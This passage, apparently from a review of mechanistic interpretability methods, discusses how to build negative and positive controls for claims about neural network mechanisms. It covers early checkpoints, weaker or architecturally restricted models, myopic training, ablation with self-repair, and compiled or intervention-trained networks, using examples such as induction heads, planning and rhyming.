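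A "thinking" model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and its natural earlier version is the base model its developers trained it from. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models already contain the steps of this reasoning, such as checking a result or backtracking. They let the base model write, and where its next token differed from the thinking model's, they used the thinking model's activations to choose one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. They then added a direction for that kind of step to the base model's activations.

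This closed about 76 percent of the gap in mathematics scores for four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but only 11 percent for four models that had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. The small gain in the second group makes it less likely that the fitting itself supplied the reasoning, because the directions for both groups came from fitting the base model to the thinking model's output.

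A base model is a risky negative control for the claim that a model trained by reinforcement learning contains a backtracking mechanism. It is a better control for the claim that training taught the model when to backtrack. It may take very little to bring out the ability in a base model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response can bring it close to its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning.

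A very early checkpoint is less likely to have the mechanism, but it may still have it. Induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, appear abruptly and early in training. In the language model OLMo 1B, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found two of the three heads in the final induction circuit after 0.3 percent of training.

### How long circuits last

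Once a circuit has formed, later checkpoints are likely to contain it too. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They looked most closely at sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the fully trained models, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

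The algorithm persisted even though individual heads gained and lost roles in it. One head in the 160-million-weight model became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after 30 billion. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each stage passed through the expected type of head. The share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that settle the final answer, and it did not shift dramatically during training. Models with up to 2.8 billion weights gave similar results, though the 160-million-weight model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used.

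A later checkpoint or a smaller model that can do the task probably contains the algorithm. A test of one particular head may come out negative on a checkpoint where a different head does the same job, so a control that contains the algorithm would appear to lack it.

Tigges and colleagues measured the algorithm only after all its types of head had appeared, so their study provides less evidence about the earlier period, where a researcher would look for a negative control. They regard circuits found in that period, when performance is poor, as generally not meaningful. They also expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the circuit also exists in models of other sizes or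 in runs with other random seeds.

### Planning in small language models

Planning a later word is closer to look-ahead in chess, and several studies have compared it across model sizes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant". The 14-billion-weight model produced "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always produced "a", and the 4- and 8-billion-weight models fell in between.

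Hanna and Ameisen looked for the mechanism with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and predict a layer's output from its input through readable features. They found features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" in cases they had gotten right. Multiplying them by five in cases a model had gotten wrong made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models. Multiplying random features did not help. The effects were much weaker when they froze all other features, so the planned word seems to influence the choice of article mostly through later features.

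The 4-billion-weight model is therefore a contaminated control for planning in the largest one, even though it often fails the task. The smallest models are safer, since they seldom had any planning features active. Their other abilities may also be closer to the largest model's than their scores suggest. In a related task, models below 14 billion weights could compute that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They got the later word right but didn't use it to choose the verb, which is close to how a negative control for planning should behave.

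Whether a small model counts as lacking the mechanism also depends on the test. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied rhyming couplets in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They computed the average difference between a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the activations at the end of a couplet's first line. This changed both the rhyme at the end of the second line and the words leading up to it. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", one model ended the second line with "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

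Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme by deleting the first line and the final word, then asking each model to supply the final word again. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that even the smallest models plan, though more weakly.

Hanna and Ameisen also steered Qwen-3 models towards new rhymes. They found that the words a model wrote under steering made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the words it had written without steering. They conclude that Qwen-3 models do little or no planning of the words before a rhyme. A small Qwen-3 model could therefore serve as a negative control according to one study and as a positive control according to the other.

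### Predicting a gradual rise

A researcher can predict that the behaviour a mechanism produces should be stronger where the mechanism is stronger, without declaring any checkpoint free of the mechanism. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They used probes on the network's activations to predict which way it would later push a box off each square and from which direction it would later step onto each square, and these predictions together looked like a plan.

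If the network uses such plans and refines them step by step, more time to compute should help it. Bush and colleagues forced it to stand still for the first five steps of each puzzle and counted how many more puzzles it solved out of 1,000. They repeated the test on checkpoints saved after every million moves of training, up to 50 million. Checkpoints whose plans the probes could read more accurately tended to gain more from waiting.

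The benefit of waiting is a better behaviour to measure than the number of puzzles solved, because a network could solve more puzzles by learning many rules of thumb without gaining anything from extra time. The team also intervened on the plans directly by adding directions from the probes to the last layer's activations. The network then took a longer route that the team had chosen 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for random directions.

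Another test is whether the mechanism appears before the behaviour during training, since a mechanism cannot produce a behaviour that comes before it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports the expected order in language models that fill in missing words, where internal structure that reflects sentence structure emerged abruptly and grammatical ability followed.

Tigges and colleagues studied successor heads, which take a number or a day of the week and raise the probability of the next one. These heads emerged at about the same time as the ability to complete a range of years correctly. The heads later weakened but the ability did not, so the graded prediction, taken strictly, failed. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been producing the ability, each with a larger effect, so the prediction should concern the whole mechanism rather than one type of part.

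### Almost everything improves during training

The main weakness of a graded comparison is that nearly everything a network does improves as it trains. In a chess network, a probe for the third move and a probe for whether the king is in check would both improve over the checkpoints. Both would correlate strongly with the share of puzzles solved, even if the network never looked ahead. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) warns that a measurement changing at the same time as the loss "should not be interpreted as mechanistic evidence".

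*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) proposes a score for how strongly a small disturbance will affect training, and tests it on ten checkpoints. The score had a correlation of 0.64 with the disturbance's final effect, but the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, had a correlation of 0.98 with the same effect. Much of the effect depended on the size of the steps.

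**Adjust for time and loss.** One remedy is to fit an equation such as

behaviour = a + b × mechanism + c × loss + d × training step + error

across the checkpoints and to require that b be clearly above zero. Another is to correlate changes between neighbouring checkpoints, which ignores a steady shared rise. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses both on 148 checkpoints, and repeats the analysis on 43 control pairs of components that match the circuit's pairs in type and in distance between layers. Adjusting for loss can hide a real effect, though, because a mechanism that matters will itself lower the loss.

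Checkpoints from one run are also not independent, and treating them as if they were makes weak evidence look strong. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) computes each correlation within a run and counts how many runs agree. If 90 out of 90 runs show a positive correlation, we can be fairly confident that at least 96 percent of such runs would.

Researchers can **vary when the mechanism appears**. If it forms early in some runs and late in others, and the timing of the behaviour shifts with it each time, the amount of training alone cannot explain the link. New random seeds may not provide this variation. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Pythia models trained with different seeds all began attending to the previous token between steps 512 and 2,000, although the location of this attention in the network varied.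 Changing the training settings is more promising. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) shows that the batch size and the length of the training texts predict when induction heads emerge, with little variation between seeds. These settings may also affect other skills, so researchers still have to check whether the timing of those skills shifted too.

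**Comparison with an unrelated skill.** For the chess claim, a researcher could track how well the network solves puzzles that need look-ahead and how well it recognises drawn endgames by their material. If the measured look-ahead follows both skills equally closely, it may only reflect general improvement. It is difficult to find a skill that improves at a similar rate but doesn't use the mechanism.

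A researcher can also compare networks that have the same loss but differ in the measured mechanism. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes with the same loss do about equally well on a range of tasks if they share the training data, architecture and tokenizer. Matching on loss is therefore a good way to match general ability, but it doesn't ensure that the mechanism is absent, and similar performance is a reason to suspect that both models have it. Networks with the same loss can still have different mechanisms. For example, the addition network had nearly the same loss at epoch 1,400, before the circuit formed, as at epoch 9,400, after it had formed.

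### Weaker networks trained separately

A separately trained network may do the same task using a different mechanism. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether language models store the coming rhyme at the line break between the two lines of a couplet. In three model families, probes could read the rhyme there more easily in larger models. But replacing the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where the new rhyme appeared up to 63 percent of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in the others, including the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

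A graded comparison between model sizes would have passed if it had relied on the probe, even though most of the models did not use the information the probe read. Llama is a useful control for the claim about Gemma because it shows that the patching test at the line break can come out negative on a model that writes rhymes. However, the evidence that Llama lacks the mechanism comes mostly from this same test, with support from a similar experiment that added a steering direction.

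A network's performance can also depend on its random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many networks to add and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, networks that differed only in their seed split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. A researcher who trains one small network and finds it weak may therefore have drawn an unlucky seed. A weak network from such a split could be an attractive control, since it has the same size, data and amount of training as a strong one, and Biderman and colleagues note that such groups can differ in their internal mechanisms. The researcher would still have to check the weak network for a partly formed version of the mechanism.

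The obvious candidate for a negative control for look-ahead is the weaker chess network that Jenner and colleagues used to filter puzzles. It would have to lack look-ahead altogether, whereas filtering only required it to fail on the right puzzles. Its small size makes a complete lack of look-ahead plausible but doesn't establish it.

### Results that would count against a claim

| Design | Result that counts against the claim | How the result could mislead |
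|---|---|---|
| One early checkpoint | The test is as positive as on the finished network, so later training did not produce what it detects | The mechanism formed before the behaviour improved |
| Graded comparison within one run | The behaviour improves well before the measured mechanism does | The test recognises only the mechanism's final form |
| Runs with different onset times | The behaviour appears at the same step in every run, whenever the mechanism forms | Another route produces the behaviour in the runs where the mechanism forms late |
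| Unrelated skill | The mechanism follows the unrelated skill as closely as the one it should explain | Both skills use the mechanism |
| Networks matched on loss | Networks with very different mechanism scores show the same behaviour | The networks reach the same behaviour by different routes |
| Separately trained weaker network | The test is as positive on a network that cannot do the task | The weaker network has the mechanism but fails to use it |

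## Can a network be built that is unable to have the mechanism?

Controlling a network's design or training can give a researcher better grounds for believing that the mechanism is absent than observing that the network performs poorly. Some designs make the mechanism impossible, and a researcher can prove that it is absent. Some training rules leave the mechanism possible but never reward it. A researcher can also remove the mechanism from a network that has learned it, but must be sure of having found all of it. Each of these changes also affects other things the network does, so the control may be a poor match for the network being studied.

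### Induction heads

The induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, is the best-studied example of a mechanism that a simple limit on a network's design rules out. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it makes the network more likely to predict that token next.

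Suppose a model has read these seven tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | D | urs | ley | met | Mrs | D |

The current token, "D", also appeared at position 2, where "urs" followed it. An induction head therefore predicts "urs". The standard circuit does this with two attention heads in different layers:

1. In the first layer, one head copies into each position a record of the token before it. Position 3 now holds "urs" and the information that "D" came before.
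2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 7 looks for a position with "D" in its record. It finds position 3 and copies "urs" to the output.

A single layer cannot implement this circuit. An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing a query from the current position with that earlier position's key. In the first layer, the key at position 3 depends only on the token "urs" and its position, so it contains no information about the "D" before it. A query for "D" would match position 2 instead, and the head would copy "D".

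### A proof that one small layer is not enough

This argument excludes the standard circuit, but a one-layer network might complete the pattern in some other way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that it cannot do so reliably unless it is very large. For sequences of n tokens, a one-layer transformer with h heads, embeddings of m numbers and p bits of precision can solve the task only if

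hmp ≥ cn

for some constant c > 0. Two layers need far less. One head in each layer and embeddings of fixed size are enough, with a precision that grows only as the logarithm of n, provided that there are no more than n different tokens.

The proof turns the network into a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If only Alice can send a message, it has to contain at least k bits. With fewer, two different sets of bits would produce the same message, and Bob would give the same answer for both, even when asked about a bit where they differ.

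Alice and Bob now write a sequence together. Bob puts "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before each of the others, and adds a final "?" at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The earlier "?" is followed by 0, so the correct continuation is 0, the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, the earlier tokens affect the final output only through a weighted average in each head. Alice can work out what each of her bits adds to that average without knowing Bob's markers. She sends Bob the totals, which are about m numbers per head, each a few times p bits long. Bob adds the contributions of his markers and computes the output. If the network always gives the right answer, Alice's message of roughly hmp bits lets Bob recover any of the k bits, so hmp has to grow in proportion to k. The sequence has n = 2k + 1 tokens, which gives the bound.

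The argument fails for two layers. After the first layer, the activations at Alice's bits depend on Bob's markers, so Alice can't compute their contributions alone.

The size condition matters in practice. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and embeddings of 768 numbers, so at 16 bits of precision one such layer has hmp = 12 × 768 × 16 = 147,456. The theorem would rule out a solution only on sequences of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. Olsson and colleagues used contexts of 512 tokens, so for a network of this size the theorem doesn't rule out some other one-layer solution. The wiring still rules out the standard circuit, whatever the network's size.

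An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot contain the standard two-step circuit, so a test that detects the circuit there is wrong. The same result on an early checkpoint could be correct, because the checkpoint may already contain the circuit.

Few mechanisms have such a proof. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports a similar one-layer limit for recognising correctly nested brackets. Intuition about how many layers a mechanism needs is unreliable. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for an induction head to match any number of recent tokens, though matching the last ten might seem to need more layers than matching only the last one. A researcher who wants a network too shallow for look-ahead in chess would first have to define look-ahead as precisely as the induction task is defined.

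### Comparing one layer with two

Olsson and colleagues used the one-layer limit to test the broader claim that induction heads produce most of a language model's in-context learning. In-context learning here means that tokens become easier to predict as the model has more preceding text. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage.

In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the one-layer model, no induction heads formed and in-context learning never developed much.

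This fits the claim, but Olsson and colleagues call it "pretty weak evidence by itself", because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in all sorts of ways. They therefore changed the attention mechanism so that one layer would be enough. In the altered network, the key at position j is a blend of its own key and the previous one:

new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own s, a number between 0 and 1 that is set during training. In the Dursley example, the key at "urs" now contains part of the key for "D", so a query for "D" can match "urs" directly.

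With this change, in-context learning did develop in one-layer models, and it developed earlier than usual in deeper ones. The altered and ordinary one-layer networks differ by only one trained number per head, so they are a much closer match than a one-layer and a two-layer network. Olsson and colleagues had also raised the rival explanation that the abrupt improvement comes from learning to combine layers in general, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. The result weakens that explanation, because the altered one-layer network has no second attention layer to combine with the first.

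However, the blended key could help with anything that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens. A further control could blend each key with the key from five positions earlier. This would add the same number of weights but lead the head to the token five places after the earlier "D" instead of the next one. If in-context learning improved just as much, that would count against the explanation based on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues are also cautious about large models, where other mechanisms may contribute.

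### Training that does not reward preparation

When no one can prove that a network is unable to have the mechanism, a researcher can change what the training rewards. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) did this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* to find out why a language model's activations contain information about tokens several places ahead.

They compare two hypotheses. Under the *pre-caching* hypothesis, the model computes things that are useless at the current position but will help at later ones. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, it computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

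Ordinary training rewards both. A language model makes a prediction at every position, and later positions can read the activations from earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the total loss. If θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the gradient is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i. The terms with j > i encourage pre-caching, because they change the computation at position i to help later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed the j > i terms and called the result *myopic training*. Later positions can still read earlier activations, but training no longer shapes those activations to improve later predictions.

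They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch. When the switch is off, it has to output xₙ. When it is on, it has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The easiest solution is to compute sin(10xₙ) as soon as xₙ arrives and add up the stored values later. Linear probes showed that a two-layer transformer with ordinary training computed the sine in its first layer. The probes could not have computed the sine from xₙ themselves, because the correlation between xₙ and sin(10xₙ) is practically zero. Depending on how often the switch was on, the ordinary network's error was between 0.003 and 0.096, and the myopic network's was between 0.97 and 1.26. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26. Myopic training therefore blocks useful pre-caching, at least in this small network.

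In natural language, it made much less difference:

| GPT-2 model with 124 million weights | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Predicts from the current token alone | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the improvement that comes from reading earlier tokens. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier computation to use, and worse later. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict only the next token while reading past activations from the frozen ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones. These results favour breadcrumbs for a model of this size.

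The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia family, up to 2.8 billion weights. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. But the myopic Pythia models may have kept some pre-caching, because they started from checkpoints that had already received ordinary training. The myopic GPT-2 started from random weights, so we can be more confident that it lacks pre-caching.

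Even a network trained from random weights may develop a mechanism that its training did not reward. Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training leads to weights that are optimal for the current position given a fixed past, but the proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is not true of real networks. A network can also acquire a computation by accident.

The training rule also has to match the claim. Myopic training still rewards a model for representing "accountant" when this helps it choose "an" as the next token, so a myopic model would be a poor negative control for the kind of planning that Hanna and Ameisen studied. It would be a better control for the claim that Gemma-3-27B stores a rhyme at the line break, because the rhyme comes many tokens later and probably does little to help predict the next word. If a probe could read the rhyme equally well from a myopic copy,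 its success on the original model would not be evidence that the model stores the rhyme for later use.

### Penalising a mechanism during training

A researcher can also add a penalty for the mechanism. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* did this with BERT models, some of whose attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, so that a verb attends to its object or a noun to its adjective. To see whether the models need this, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

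total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative λ promotes it. The results for each version are averages over three random seeds, measured after 100,000 training steps. The BLiMP test checks whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing scores 0.50. GLUE is a set of general language tasks.

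| Grammatical attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppression made the models worse at grammar, but it also made them worse in general. The promoted models were weaker still by loss and on GLUE, yet they did as well as ordinary models on BLiMP, so general weakness need not lower the BLiMP score. However, promotion may have both harmed grammar through general weakness and helped it through the extra attention.

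The suppressed models also show how a network can replace a missing mechanism. They kept about 70 percent of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing on BLiMP. Their loss began to fall sharply around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training, and for a while was lower than the other versions' loss. The researchers infer that the models were learning an alternative strategy that normally competes with grammatical attention. After long suppression, lifting the penalty no longer produced the usual sudden rise in grammatical attention.

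The penalty discourages direct attention between grammatically linked words but doesn't make it impossible, and it affects only what its formula measures. Information about grammar can still reach a word indirectly, through other words. A suppressed BERT is therefore a good negative control for the claim that a network has direct attention between linked words, but a doubtful one for the claim that it processes grammar at all.

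### Removing a mechanism after training

Ablating a trained network takes much less compute than training another one. However, the remaining weights developed alongside the ablated part, which can mislead a researcher in two ways.

Removing a structure from a trained network may cause more damage than the loss of its function would, because later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training and may fail for that reason. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* describes how a structure could matter early in training, then become useless, yet be so entangled with other parts that removing it causes harm. A network trained without the structure from the start might do just as well.

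The damage may also be too small, because later layers can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured how strongly every other layer directly supported the original answer.

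The network compensated for ablations in two ways. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer's score. Some later MLP layers, which process each position separately and normally reduce the leading answer's score, reduced it less. Together, these effects restored about 70 percent of the score lost to ablations in the middle of the network. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network, so training with missing parts cannot explain the compensation.

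*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that networks also compensate for the removal of single heads, across several model families and on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

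Compensation can happen without a backup copy of the mechanism taking over. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of it to normalisation, in which the network divides its activations by their overall size before producing its output. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the division increases the effect of everything that remains on the output.

Some apparent compensation may also come from the loss of a correction that the next layer normally makes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, even without intervention. The correction grows with the size of the previous layer's contribution, so ablating a layer probably removes some of the next layer's correction too. The total effect would then be smaller than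 the ablated layer's own contribution.

An ablated network is a reasonable negative control only if the researcher also checks the parts that could take over, such as the backup head in Leela's layer 13. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed every induction head it could identify from three language models and tested them on artificial sequences that they had to learn from context. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. The 3-billion-weight model became much worse but stayed above chance, so it had either more induction heads or another way to do part of the task.

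### Planning with fewer steps

Networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, illustrate how hard it is to rule out a mechanism by restricting a network's design. Many of those studied are DRC networks, which *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) tested in several sizes. A DRC(D, N) network has D layers, runs through them N times before each move, and has a memory that lasts from one move to the next.

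Bush and colleagues found plans in a DRC(3,3) network, which seemed to refine them at each repetition. An obvious candidate for a negative control is a network that cannot repeat its layers. But the networks that researchers have tested still contain plans:

| Network | Layers in sequence per move | Memory between moves | Evidence of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | Yes | Probes read a plan, and changing it changes the moves |
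| DRC(9,1) | 9 | Yes | The same, mainly in layers 6 to 9 |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | Yes | The same |
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | Yes | Main findings for DRC(3,3) also hold |
| ResNet | 24 blocks | No | Probes read a plan, and changing it changes the moves |

DRC(9,1) doesn't repeat its layers within a move, but its nine layers allow as many sequential steps as three layers used three times. It solved 94.2 percent of new levels. When Bush and colleagues made it wait for five steps before moving, it solved a further 5.3 percent of medium-difficulty levels. DRC(1,9) solved 84.9 percent of new levels and gained only 0.8 percent from waiting.

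The ResNet has neither repetitions nor memory. Probes of its layers became more accurate up to about layer 10 for box movements and up to about layer 16 for the player's movements. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network refines its plan from layer to layer, using different weights in each.

DRC(1,1) reduces the computation per move far more. Even so, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that their main findings about DRC(3,3) also hold for DRC(1,1), probably because its memory lets it continue a calculation over several moves. They also found that DRC(3,3) sometimes walks the player in circles before a move it cannot undo, and that its plan changes 60 percent faster during these detours. Limiting the computation per move therefore does little to prevent planning if the network can take extra moves to compute.

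A later paper, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), also suggests that depth and memory can partly replace each other. Its best Sokoban network with memory between moves used four layers, while its best network without that memory used eight and scored lower.

To exclude plans by design, a researcher would have to limit how far information can travel. In these networks, a convolution combines each square's activations with those of its immediate neighbours. If a network had only one such convolution, no memory and no other link between distant squares, a square's activations could not depend on a wall four squares away, so they could not hold a plan that takes the wall into account. But such a network would play so badly that it would hardly be a better match for the trained network than one with random weights.

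Whether a network can serve as a negative control also depends on which mechanism the claim is about. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan (a sequence of future actions) from search (comparing several possible plans and choosing the best). They found good evidence that DRC(3,3) has plans but none that it assigns values to competing plans, and they tentatively conclude that it does not search in this sense. If they are right, DRC(3,3) could be a negative control for a test of search and a positive control for a test of plans.

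### Separating a missing mechanism from general weakness

If a test is positive on the target and negative on the restricted network, the restriction may have removed the mechanism, or it may have made the network too weak to give a positive result. One way to tell is to compare the restricted network with an ordinary one that performs equally well. The suppressed BERT models ended with a loss of 2.02, which ordinary BERT models reach during training before ending at 1.77. If an ordinary checkpoint with a loss of 2.02 already did better on grammar, general weakness would not explain the suppressed models' lower score.

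Two networks of the same size can perform very differently. *Looped Actor* (2026) describes a network that passes its activations through the same layers several times before it acts, and compares it with two networks that don't. One has the same number of weights, and the other uses the same amount of computation. On Sokoban levels, the network with the same number of weights learned almost nothing, so a negative result on it would mean little. The network with equal computation is a closer match, but it may plan across its layers as the ResNet does.

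*Looped Actor* also includes tasks that require less planning. On these, the looped network did about as well as the network with equal computation, but it did much better on tasks that depend heavily on planning. If the equal-computation network were weaker in general, it should have done worse on both kinds of task, so this pattern is better evidence that the loops help with planning in particular.

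Another remedy is to restrict an irrelevant part by the same amount. In the study that removed induction heads, removing an equal number of other randomly chosen heads had little or no effect. A similar control for the suppression experiment would penalize attention between random pairs of words at the same distances as the grammatically linked ones. If the network's grammar worsened just as much, the cause would be the loss of freedom in where to attend.

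A restricted network that matches the unrestricted network's performance is more likely to have learned a substitute for the mechanism, so the researcher also needs to look for one. A one-layer transformer, for example, can learn skip-trigrams, which are rules such as "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) looked for contributions of this kind in two-layer networks by removing the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output while leaving the induction circuit intact. At the end of training, this reduced accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent. Earlier in training, the same removal did more harm, which suggests that the first-layer heads were helping in another way before the induction heads took over.

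## What do networks with planted mechanisms show?

Researchers can plant a mechanism by choosing an algorithm and building a network that runs it. They then know what the network computes, whereas with a random, weaker or restricted network they have to argue about it. The planted network is a positive control, used to check whether a test finds the algorithm. A network built to give the same outputs by a different algorithm can be a negative control. With enough of both, researchers can count how often a test is wrong before using it on a network like Leela's, where nobody knows the right answer.

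### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to plant a mechanism is to write the algorithm as a program and translate it into weights, without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation that treats each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that averages values over selected positions becomes an attention head. The compiler gives each variable directions in the activations that no other variable uses.

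One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It marks every "x" with a 1, selects each position together with all earlier ones, and averages the marks over the selected positions. The compiled network has 14 activations per position. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. On the sequence x, a, c, x, the layers do the following:

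| Layer | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| First MLP layer writes the mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer writes the fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second MLP layer | no change | no change | no change | no change |

At the last position, the attention head averages the four marks to get (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The idle layers are there only because a transformer alternates between attention and MLP layers.

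Even this tiny network can expose a faulty test. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the mark and concludes that the network computes the mark wherever the probe succeeds. The probe would succeed at the input, because a token's embedding already shows whether the token is an "x". We know the researcher's conclusion is wrong because this network does not compute the mark until the first MLP layer, but we could not be sure of that in an ordinary trained network.

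### Training a network to run an algorithm

A second method lets training find the weights but constrains what they compute. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call it interchange intervention training. The researcher assigns each variable V of the algorithm to a fixed set of neurons, N(V). Training then performs interchange interventions on those neurons, with b as the base input and s as the source. The loss is

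Σ Loss(algorithm's output on b with V taken from s, network's output on b with N(V) taken from s)

summed over pairs of inputs. An alignment map is fitted to a network that stays fixed. Here the assignment stays fixed and the network changes to suit it. If the loss reaches zero on all pairs, the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every such swap.

A small network for AND shows what this adds to ordinary training. Its two hidden neurons are

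h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q, h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sums for the four inputs are 0, 0.5, 0.55 and 1.05, so all four answers are right. We assign p to h₁ and q to h₂. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap h₁. The sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". The algorithm predicts 1 AND 1, which is "true". Of the 32 possible swaps, 16 for each neuron, six go wrong, and the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25 percent.

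After a single training step on one of the failed swaps, all 32 swaps matched the algorithm. The network's answers to the four ordinary inputs stayed the same, so no behavioural test could have distinguished the network before the step from the one after it.

### Parts outside the planted circuit

Interchange intervention training never intervenes on neurons that have no variable assigned to them, so those neurons may end up contributing to the network's output. A test that correctly identifies them would then appear to be wrong. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found in *INTERPBENCH* that swapping activations outside the planted circuit often changed the output of networks trained this way.

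Their strict version of the training adds a penalty for such effects:

Σ Loss(correct answer for b, network's output on b with U taken from s)

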